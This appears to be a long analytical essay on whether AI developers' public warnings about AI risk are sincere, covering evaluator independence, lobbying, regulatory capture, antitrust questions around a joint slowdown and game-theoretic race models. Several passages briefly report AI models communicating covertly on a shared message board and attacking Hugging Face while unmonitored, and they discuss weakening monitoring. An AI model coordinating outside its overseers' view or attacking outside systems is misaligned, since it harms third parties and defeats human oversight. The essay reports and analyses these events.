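Apollo's terms let OpenAI limit what is disclosed without controlling Apollo's findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Information from conversations with employees is more restricted. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings.

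### How independent are the evaluators?

Karpf thinks Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is misleading, because banks admit supervisors only because the law requires it. He also doubts that the evaluators can resist the industry's salaries. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning a fifth of that, $80,000, for similar work at a nearby desk might soon apply to join Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, whose accounts the firm approved before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

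The critic SE Gyges made a more specific case against METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). The most serious objection concerns METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands, and Anthropic could end METR's access whenever it chose.

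METR's funding is harder to assess. Gyges traced $10 million of it to a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving intended the money to reach METR, but admits there is no proof. METR does accept free tokens (the units of AI use that developers sell), which would be worth millions of dollars.

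METR has published policies that address some of these points. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It uses the free tokens for research and engineering, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. METR also secured about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can hire more people and would survive financially if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

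But METR needs access as well as money. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledged that needing good relationships with companies made METR less willing to challenge redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but the admission is good evidence for the critics, because it shows that an evaluator can soften a report without taking money from the company.

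In November, METR said publicly that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast the company was accelerating. METR probably would have kept quiet if it only wanted to please Anthropic. It also has more freedom than it once did. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, and nobody should have considered that work an audit.

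Admitting evaluators is also riskier for a company than publishing a safety policy, especially if it has something to hide. Outsiders can question its staff, and every new person with access creates another way for secrets to leak. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Because Anthropic accepted these risks, the access is fairly good evidence that it wants outsiders to check its work. But the access is a much weaker restraint on the company, because METR cannot stop a training run and Anthropic can stop admitting evaluators.

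### A promise withdrawn

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its safety policy's commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. The company argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also pointed out that the federal government had made little progress on AI safety.

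RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended this reasoning with some rough numbers. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic develops superhuman AI first and 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of being first, the chance of a good outcome while it stays in the race is

0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.68, or 68%.

If Anthropic stops, the chance falls to 60%. A company that sincerely feared disaster could therefore decide to continue.

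But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If competition from Anthropic makes every developer hurry, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than eight percentage points no matter who wins, Anthropic should stop. Amodei accepts that leading the field speeds it up. A company also has an incentive to overestimate how much safer it is than its rivals, and nobody has measured that difference.

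The timing of the change counts against Anthropic. A promise to pause is easy to make while the danger is remote, and Anthropic dropped it in the same winter that Amodei wrote that AI might build its own successor within one or two years. But nine months later, the company delayed a training run when no promise required it to, and a voluntary delay is better evidence of concern than one required by a policy. Still, the public can no longer rely on Anthropic to pause under conditions it described in advance.

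OpenAI's record is less consistent. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while they could use a shared message board, and noticed this only after the models attacked Hugging Face. The company had warned since its founding about AI that people might fail to control, yet it was not watching its models closely enough to see them communicating. It has also reportedly closed its Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks from its models. The closure would be strong evidence against OpenAI's sincerity if the work stopped, but weak evidence if other teams took it over.

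Both companies kept launching products and seeking money. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market debut, which came less than two weeks before *Part 2*. The share sale fits Amodei's belief that Anthropic must stay at the frontier, but it is not evidence of his concern. Amodei claimed that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz responded that the company sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

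### Lobbying and political money

A company that asks for regulation in public could work against it in private. Federal law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not which side they take. Disclosures for 2025 show that Anthropic and OpenAI each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying, while Meta spent more than $26 million. Meta's figure covers lobbying on many subjects besides AI, so it is a poor measure of how hard the company fought AI rules.

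The companies' positions on particular bills are more informative. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill and said such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

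OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 was compatible with Altman's Senate testimony, since he had asked for a federal agency. Its March 2025 proposals to the White House are harder to reconcile with that testimony. Less than two years after asking for compulsory licences, the company asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and protection from state AI laws. In September 2026, Altman preferred to act without waiting for a law, which was closer to the 2025 position.

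Anthropic's lobbying has matched its public statements more closely. Amodei campaigned in 2025 against a federal proposal to stop states from regulating AI, and the company endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law. He still opposed broad limits on state laws in November 2026, when Anthropic was much larger and had more to lose from such laws. Anthropic was asking legislators for what it said it wanted, whether or not these rules would also hurt its competitors.

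In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports political candidates who favour AI safeguards. A rival group, Leading the Future, campaigns against a patchwork of state AI laws and began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. One of its main backers is Greg Brockman, who in November 2026 joined Altman in proposing shared limits on superintelligence. Brockman supported the group as an individual, not on behalf of OpenAI. His money has gone towards opposing some rules that already exist or could soon pass, though someone could consistently oppose state laws and want national or international limits.

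Meta has also funded political groups that support candidates friendly to the AI industry. This conflicts less with Meta's public statements than it would with OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because Meta's leaders have warned much less about superhuman AI.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file a document describing its business and its main risks. Anthropic warns in its filing that AI could cause catastrophic or existential harm. That warning might seem more credible than one in an essay, because investors can sue if a filing misstates or omits something material. The company can be liable even for a good-faith mistake.

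But the law gives companies much more reason to include a risk than to leave one out. If Anthropic failed to mention a danger that later made its shares collapse, investors could argue that the company had misled them. They would have little basis to sue over a listed danger that never appeared. Lawyers therefore advise companies to list many unlikely problems.

If a concerned developer would include the warning with probability 0.95 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.9, seeing the warning would raise an observer's estimate that Anthropic was concerned from 50% to only about 51%. These numbers are illustrative, but the 0.9 should be high in Anthropic's case because Amodei had already published several essays about the dangers of AI, and omitting those dangers from the filing would have been legally risky. The warning therefore largely repeats evidence that the essays had already provided.

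In the filing, Anthropic gave investors the same warning it gave legislators, which is some evidence of consistency. But the warning may not have made the shares harder to sell. Karpf notes that Anthropic was also promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. An investor who believed that AI was powerful enough to threaten humanity might more easily believe in a market that large.

Legal liability is more useful when a company makes factual claims about its own conduct than when it warns that AI might one day be catastrophic, because such a general warning is almost impossible to disprove. If Anthropic told investors that evaluators had employee-like access when it had secretly locked them out, or that it had observed a 14-day wait when it had not, the investors might be able to prove the statement false.

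## The case that the warnings serve the companies

Critics distrusted the warnings long before the companies delayed anything. When Amodei published his June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance and of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Critics have since added that the companies want permission to form a cartel, and that they use safety to look better than their rivals. These accusations often appear together, but a company would profit differently in each case, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

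### Danger as advertising

Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. If a developer warns that its model could break into a bank's computers, the bank may buy the model to find the weak points before a criminal does.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument at a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September 2026. He said people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, and asked, "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) quotes him as saying "manufacturing a problem", which sounds more like an accusation of fraud than his actual words. His remark was about cybersecurity, but in July he had called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense".

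Huang has his own financial reasons to want people to be calm. Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion in August, about 93% of it from the data centre business. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Axios that Huang was "talking his own book", meaning he was promoting his own investments, but was also a genuine optimist. Amodei could likewise be serving his company's interests and be sincere in his fears.

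The advertising explanation fits warnings about misuse better than warnings about losing control. A bank might pay for a model that finds flaws in software, but it has little reason to want one that ignores instructions. When Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was losing one of its main ways to monitor its models, he gave cautious customers a reason to wait.

Sales figures don't settle whether the warnings serve the companies. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025. The warnings may have helped, but much of the demand was for coding tools, which customers can judge by testing them on their own software.

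Some investors think the warnings are bad for business. Gavin Baker complained on the *All-In* podcast that Amodei was turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that the public's distrust came mainly from the industry's failure to deliver on its promises, such as curing cancer, and that "a glitzy marketing campaign" wouldn't fix it. Baker and Huang could both be right, because the same essay might persuade a bank's head of technology that Claude is powerful and persuade people in a small town to oppose a data centre.

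In a 2025 interview, Anderson Cooper told Amodei that some people considered Anthropic's warnings "safety theater" and good for business. Amodei answered that the company would sometimes be wrong but was "calling it as best we can", according to Reason (2025). An insincere executive could have given the same answer. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, is a more useful witness because he resigned from the company in September 2026. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". But his statement is mainly evidence of what researchers believe, and a company can use its researchers' sincere fears to sell its products.

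### Rules modelled on the leader

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" (quoted in the Washington Examiner). He has since argued that only Anthropic could easily comply with the strict rules it wants.

Capture usually involves an existing regulator. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a main-route airline). The United States has no comparable regulator for frontier AI, so Sacks is accusing Anthropic of capturing the rules while legislators are still writing them.

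Karpf argues that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Suppose a law made every frontier developer admit evaluators at a cost of $50 million a year. Anthropic would spend little extra because it already pays for evaluators, but a rival without them would have to pay the full $50 million. Amodei's 2025 proposal for a national transparency standard favored the leading developers in the same way. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies, although no federal law required it.

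The cost would fall most heavily on small companies, but Amodei replied to Sacks and Baker that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also recommended aiming a frontier AI law at large developers rather than particular models or uses.

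These exemptions largely answer the charge that Anthropic wants to crush small start-ups. They don't help a company large enough to fall under the rules but well behind the leaders, which may be the kind most likely to challenge Anthropic. Still, compliance would cost little compared with chips. If a frontier model cost $5 billion to train, a $50 million evaluation would add 1%. A power to delay a model's release could do such a company much more damage, because the company might run out of money while it waited.

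Developers of open-weight models have a stronger complaint. Anyone can download and modify their models, so they can't recall one if a regulator later finds a fault. In July 2026 Sacks criticized treating Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his argument that this label would discourage other companies from building on Chinese models, as the American companies Thinking Machines and Cursor had done with Kimi K2.5. He said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

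Anthropic would gain if fewer companies used free open-weights models. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" and also deal with their specific risks. But developers of these models couldn't comply with a rule that required them to fix dangerous models after release.

Other evidence for capture is poor. Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", and Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. The claim is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic wants from Congress.

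Companies can also use their influence to keep rules weak. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts, who mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider. For example, a developer that talks constantly about extinction might draw attention away from copyright or jobs.

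*We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) calls Anthropic's draft federal bill "a bad joke". It quotes Politico's description of the bill, under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Anthropic did not invent these thresholds, since California's SB 53 has similar language, but they are high for a law meant to prevent disasters. The attack on Hugging Face did little economic damage, so to block the model behind it, officials would have had to show that it was about to do something far worse.

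Critics who agree that Anthropic shouldn't write the rules disagree about the alternative. Sacks warned that a "DMV for AI", named after the offices that license American drivers, would make models wait for approval. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though large chains can meet food safety rules more easily. A frontier model costs far more than a restaurant, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a rule can be worth having even if it slightly favours large firms.

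*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) criticises Trump for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also opposes leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) similarly takes Anthropic's warning seriously but objects to using it as cover for entrenching American laboratories. Sacks sees regulatory capture as a reason to regulate less, whereas Noah sees it as a reason to keep the companies from designing the regulation.

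### When slowing down together becomes a cartel

A developer can legally slow down on its own, but an agreement among several to slow down is riskier because section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat the worst of these, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by proving that the agreements had benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

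*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how cooperation on safety could lead companies to restrict output, divide up markets or share sensitive information. A joint slowdown resembles a restriction on output. Suppose four companies each charge $20 a month and would release better models in January if they competed. If they agree to wait until July, a subscriber pays $120 for six more months of the old model, and none of the four loses customers to a faster rival. The companies may also save billions of dollars on training.

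Good intentions may not be a defence in antitrust cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, refusing to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers who said competition was making them reckless would be making a similar argument.

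The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, suggests asking whether a collaboration is likely to harm consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. By that test, two companies could probably share a method for detecting deceptive models. An agreement to improve their models more slowly would be much harder to justify, since its purpose is to delay innovation.

In September Amodei wrote that government mediation would help and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

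Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and the companies' decision to go ahead as proof of intent. They do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake.

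Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paying subscribers as the people the slowdown might have harmed. The plaintiffs want treble damages, or three times the loss. If a jury decided the slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $30 each, the companies would owe $900 million.

The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed on something. Lehane's statement helps their case, but discussing safety is different from agreeing on a pace of development. Altman answered Amodei with his own terms, and in the following months the two companies adopted different measures. They also kept releasing stronger models, which would be unexpected if they had formed a cartel to delay them.

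Sacks had refused the antitrust waiver before anyone sued. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He thought product liability and market pressure already gave them enough reason to be careful. In an interview reported by 凤凰网, citing Bloomberg, he said the companies seemed to be treating safe products as something they could trade for exemptions from antitrust law and liability. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

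Sacks is right that a company needs no waiver to make its own product safe. But he told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". He may have meant that each company should decide alone, but then neither would know whether the other had stopped. If he meant that they should agree with each other, they would be doing what the plaintiffs accuse them of. In June, Lawfare highlighted a leading developer's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably did the same. That condition makes commercial sense, but it makes an agreement hard to avoid.

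It is unclear how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei publicly described a narrow waiver for conversations, but according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let rivals compare test results, while a broad one could let them decide together how quickly customers get better products. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse", though they think safety talks could go ahead with the right structure.

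Lawmakers could protect safety research without approving a cartel. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead proposed a safe harbour modelled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, or official guidance that courts should judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* proposes targeted help for companies that want to stop Chinese laboratories from copying their models' abilities. Even this help would have commercial value, because it would protect the leading companies from cheaper competitors.

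Embedded evaluators would make an agreement between the companies easier to enforce, whether it was beneficial or harmful. Many cartels collapse because members secretly cheat, and an evaluator inside each company could detect this. A speed limit is therefore safer if a public agency sets it, as Amodei proposed in November. The companies would obey a law instead of a private agreement, and officials could consider the interests of customers as well as developers.

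### Competing to look responsible

A reputation for safety can help a developer win customers and hire staff. Most customers can't inspect a model's training, so a hospital choosing between two similar products may pick the one from the company that seems more careful. Karpf notes that some top engineers receive offers of eight or nine figures. If Anthropic's reputation persuaded ten of them to accept $5 million less than a rival would pay, the company would save $50 million.

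In his September essay, Amodei openly described safety as something AI companies should compete over. His "race to the top" depends on companies profiting from good behaviour. The profit becomes a problem only if looking safe is much cheaper than being safe and customers can't tell the difference. CTB with Zhou Zhou point out that Anthropic announced its Accenture partnership only six days after Amodei called for evaluators. That speed is consistent with both a public cause and a sales campaign.

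One dispute showed how easily safety can become a contest over image. On 25 November, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, spoke up for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

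Anthropic answered that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

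Wang and Altman gave up nothing by defending human control, and they gained a chance to look more trustworthy than Anthropic, which had built its reputation on safety. Five days later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. But Altman had already declared himself "on Team Humanity" in September, so he did not adopt the position just to exploit Anthropic's embarrassment. The dispute is weak evidence of what any of them believes, and comparing how often each company lets AI make important decisions without a person checking them would be better evidence.

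### Who would gain from each request

The companies' proposals would likely help some parts of the industry and hurt others if the leader is a company like Anthropic, which already publishes its safety practices and gives evaluators access.

| Request | Leader | Followers | Open-weight developers | Chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety practices | Gains slightly, as it already publishes them | Large ones pay to catch up; small ones are often exempt | Like other followers | Little effect |
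| Outside tests and a power to block release | Faces delays first but can afford them | Have less money to survive a delay | Lose most, as they can't recall a model | Lose sales if training slows |
| Embedded evaluators | Gains, as it already has them | Must pay and admit outsiders | Like other followers, if the law covers them | Little effect |
| Capability thresholds | Loses ground if it has to stop first | Gain time to catch up | Gain time, but may be unable to publish stronger models | Lose sales if training slows |
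| Antitrust waiver for a joint slowdown | Can keep its lead and spend less | Members save money; outsiders can catch up | Gain if they stay outside | Lose sales |
| Chip export controls | Gains protection from Chinese rivals | American ones gain too | Chinese ones lose most | Lose sales |
| Full liability and stricter state laws | Loses, as it has the most money to sue for | Lose, with less money for lawyers | Risk lawsuits over models they can't recall | Little effect |

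Chip export controls fit the accusation of self-interest well because Anthropic buys chips and doesn't sell them. Nvidia would bear much of the cost, while Anthropic's Chinese competitors would find it harder to train models. The Washington Examiner describes these controls, disclosure laws and new liability costs as barriers that Anthropic wants to impose on its competitors.

Pacing's effect on the leader's advantage depends on how the rule is designed. Suppose the leader is five points ahead on Epoch's index and both companies are improving by 14 points a year. If a rule halves both rates, the leader stays five points ahead. If the leader instead has to stop at a threshold, the follower catches up in a little over four months. In September Amodei thought coordinated pacing could give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Under the thresholds he preferred by November,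 the leader could lose more of its advantage, unless its safety work was far enough ahead to satisfy the regulator and let it continue.

Of Anthropic's requests, the one on liability most clearly could hurt the company. If a developer had a 1% chance each year of carelessly causing $10 billion in damage, immunity from lawsuits would be worth about $100 million a year. Amodei's November outline offers no such immunity, which also answers Sacks's complaint that the companies wanted an approval process to replace product liability. Europe's new rules go further than the reasonable-care standard Amodei supports. According to Constantin, from 9 December they apply strict liability to standalone software, so a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful.

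In 2025 Amodei argued against a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws because AI would advance too far in that time. This position is also costly for Anthropic, which might have to follow several sets of rules instead of one. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* interpreted even this as an attempt to reduce competition. That is possible, since state laws could hurt smaller rivals more. But if Amodei had supported the freeze, critics could have said that he wanted to escape regulation. His choice is therefore very weak evidence about his motives, since either one could be called selfish.

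### Self-interest without bad faith

A company can profit from a policy and still support it sincerely. If listeners ignored everyone who stood to gain, they would have to ignore Huang's reassurances along with Amodei's warnings. They can learn more from the details that a selfish company would have written differently, such as who has to obey a rule and whether the company stays liable.

Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but he objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. "All" is too strong, given Amodei's positions on state laws in 2025 and on liability two months after Karpf wrote. But Anthropic did withdraw its promise to pause, and it can still change its voluntary measures at will.

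Sincere people can also propose rules that favour themselves without noticing. Amodei knows Anthropic's safeguards better than anyone else's and presumably thinks they are good, so he would be likely to recommend them to legislators. In his June essay, he acknowledged that regulators often lack the information they need to make good decisions. They may turn to developers for it, and developers can then influence which dangers the law covers and what counts as an adequate test. The New Republic argues that executives encourage this dependence by talking about AI as something almost mystical. People who believe that only developers understand AI may think nobody else is qualified to regulate it.

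The remedy is the same whether or not Amodei is sincere. Legislators could pay for their own testers and ask rivals, open-weight developers and customers to challenge a company's draft before it becomes law. The government could also use its existing powers. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm from their products. Even Sacks, who opposes an industry-wide slowdown, told Bloomberg that transparency and auditing standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the companies.

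## Do the warnings reveal a race, or speed one up?

Companies can develop AI quickly without racing, because in a race each one goes faster than it thinks is safe. A developer's warning can point to a race if the developer admits that competition keeps it from slowing down, discloses how close it is to a more powerful system, or offers to slow down if others do. Admissions help outsiders recognise a race, and offers may slow it down. Disclosures may speed it up, because a company that learns it is behind has a reason to hurry.

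People at AI companies often admitted in 2026 that they were in a race. Amodei called AI development "a race" when he announced Anthropic's training delay, and the employees who signed the July statement said competition kept any company from slowing alone. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI before joining and then leaving Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race", according to Fortune (2026). He thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If so, many of them may be moving fast because they see less danger. A company that considers its own speed safe isn't racing in the strict sense, even if it competes hard. But Pachocki's account of competitive pressure suggests that at least some senior people at OpenAI would prefer to go slower.

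Some disclosures could help a rival more than others. Amodei's statement that AI was advancing "drastically faster" confirmed a trend but gave competitors no figures to compare with their own. OpenAI's perplexity scores let them compare their models directly with OpenAI's.

Most offers depended on what other developers did. Amodei unconditionally committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, but he wanted developers to set limits on speed together. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who wanted "a lawful, verifiable way to work together" on the pace of releases. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

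### Two games

Game theory helps explain when such an offer can work. Suppose two companies each choose to pace or to race. The numbers below are what each choice is worth to the company making it.

| The other company's choice | Value of pacing | Value of racing in a prisoner's dilemma | Value of racing in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Race | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the rival paces, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both paced. Talk doesn't change this, because a company that believes its rival's promise to pace will race to get 5, and the rival knows this.

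The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Only one number is different: racing alone is worth 3, so a company that expects its rival to pace would rather pace too. It races only if it fears that the rival will. Let *p* be the probability that the rival paces. On average, pacing is then worth 4*p*, while racing is worth

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*.

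Pacing is better when 4*p* > 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be greater than two thirds.

A company that sees a 75% chance that its rival will pace expects a payoff of 3 from pacing and 2.75 from racing, so it paces. Suppose the rival then announces that it has nearly automated its research, and the company lowers its estimate to 60%. The expected payoff is now 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so the company races. A warning could therefore start a race between two companies that would both rather avoid one.

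A warning could also raise *p*. Schulman wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A company in a stag hunt needs common knowledge because even a rival that wants to pace will race if it expects to be left behind.

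### Why a promise may not be enough

The game theorist Robert Aumann objected to this hopeful view in 1990. A company that intends to race in the stag hunt gets 3 if its rival paces and only 2 if its rival races. It therefore wants the rival to pace, and will encourage this by promising to pace too. A company that intends to keep its word will make the same promise, so the promise shouldn't change the rival's estimate of *p*.

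Farrell and Rabin found this argument strong but suspected that talking would still help. If a company expects its rival to believe its promise, it does best by keeping it, because pacing together is worth 4 and cheating only 3. The rival therefore has some reason to trust the promise, though not much if it suspects that the game is really a prisoner's dilemma.

With verification, companies don't have to rely only on each other's promises, so they need much less trust to pace. Suppose evaluators have a 50% chance of catching a company that secretly races, early enough for its rival to start racing too, so that both get 2. In the stag hunt, secretly racing against a company that paces is now worth 2.5 on average instead of 3, while the company that trusted its rival gets 1 instead of 0. If *p* is the probability that the rival paces, pacing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2.5*p*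 + 2(1 − *p*), so pacing is better whenever *p* is above 40%.

The same check turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. It lowers the value of racing alone from 5 to 3.5, which is less than the 4 from pacing together, so talk can now help. This supports Amodei's view that embedded evaluators are "the key step for *verifiability*" of any pacing commitment. But the rival has to learn what the evaluators found. If a confidentiality agreement stops the evaluators from reporting a secret training run, the rival cannot respond and the calculation no longer holds.

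### When fear of disaster is enough

Real companies can change speed many times, which neither game allows. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can race, pause or choose any speed in between at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face some risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms care only about profit, so they ignore harm to everyone else.

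If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, either outcome can last, as in the stag hunt. Faster safety research favours pacing because the firms give up less by waiting for it. Greater concern for future profits also favours pacing.

Restraint can be worthwhile even if the risk of disaster isn't enormous. Suppose two evenly matched firms' profits would grow by 5% a year if both raced, but safety research can keep up with only 60% of full speed. If both firms slow to that speed, their profits grow by 3% a year. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the firms are better off slowing down together if racing would carry a risk of disaster above about 2% a year. A risk just above 2% might not stop them from racing, though, because each might still be tempted to pull ahead alone.

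In this model, a warning can slow a race just by being convincing. If Amodei persuades Altman that a disaster is likely and would ruin OpenAI too, Altman has a selfish reason to slow down, even if he doesn't trust Anthropic.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It models a race in which the winner gains a large advantage and the players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The intuition is that a catastrophe would hurt a company just as much if its rival caused it, so if the rival will keep racing anyway, a company that stops gives up its chance at the advantage without avoiding the danger.

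The two models differ mainly on whether restraint by one company can lead to restraint by the other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that pauses can benefit from its rival's wish to avoid disaster, and it can start again if the rival doesn't slow down. That seems closer to how AI companies behave while they are releasing one system after another. The pessimistic model would fit better if the next breakthrough gave one company a permanent lead. Warnings about recursive self-improvement can therefore encourage either restraint or racing, since they suggest both that the danger is high and that a company in second place might never catch up.

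### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

The best-known model of an AI race gives companies a reason to keep quiet about their progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

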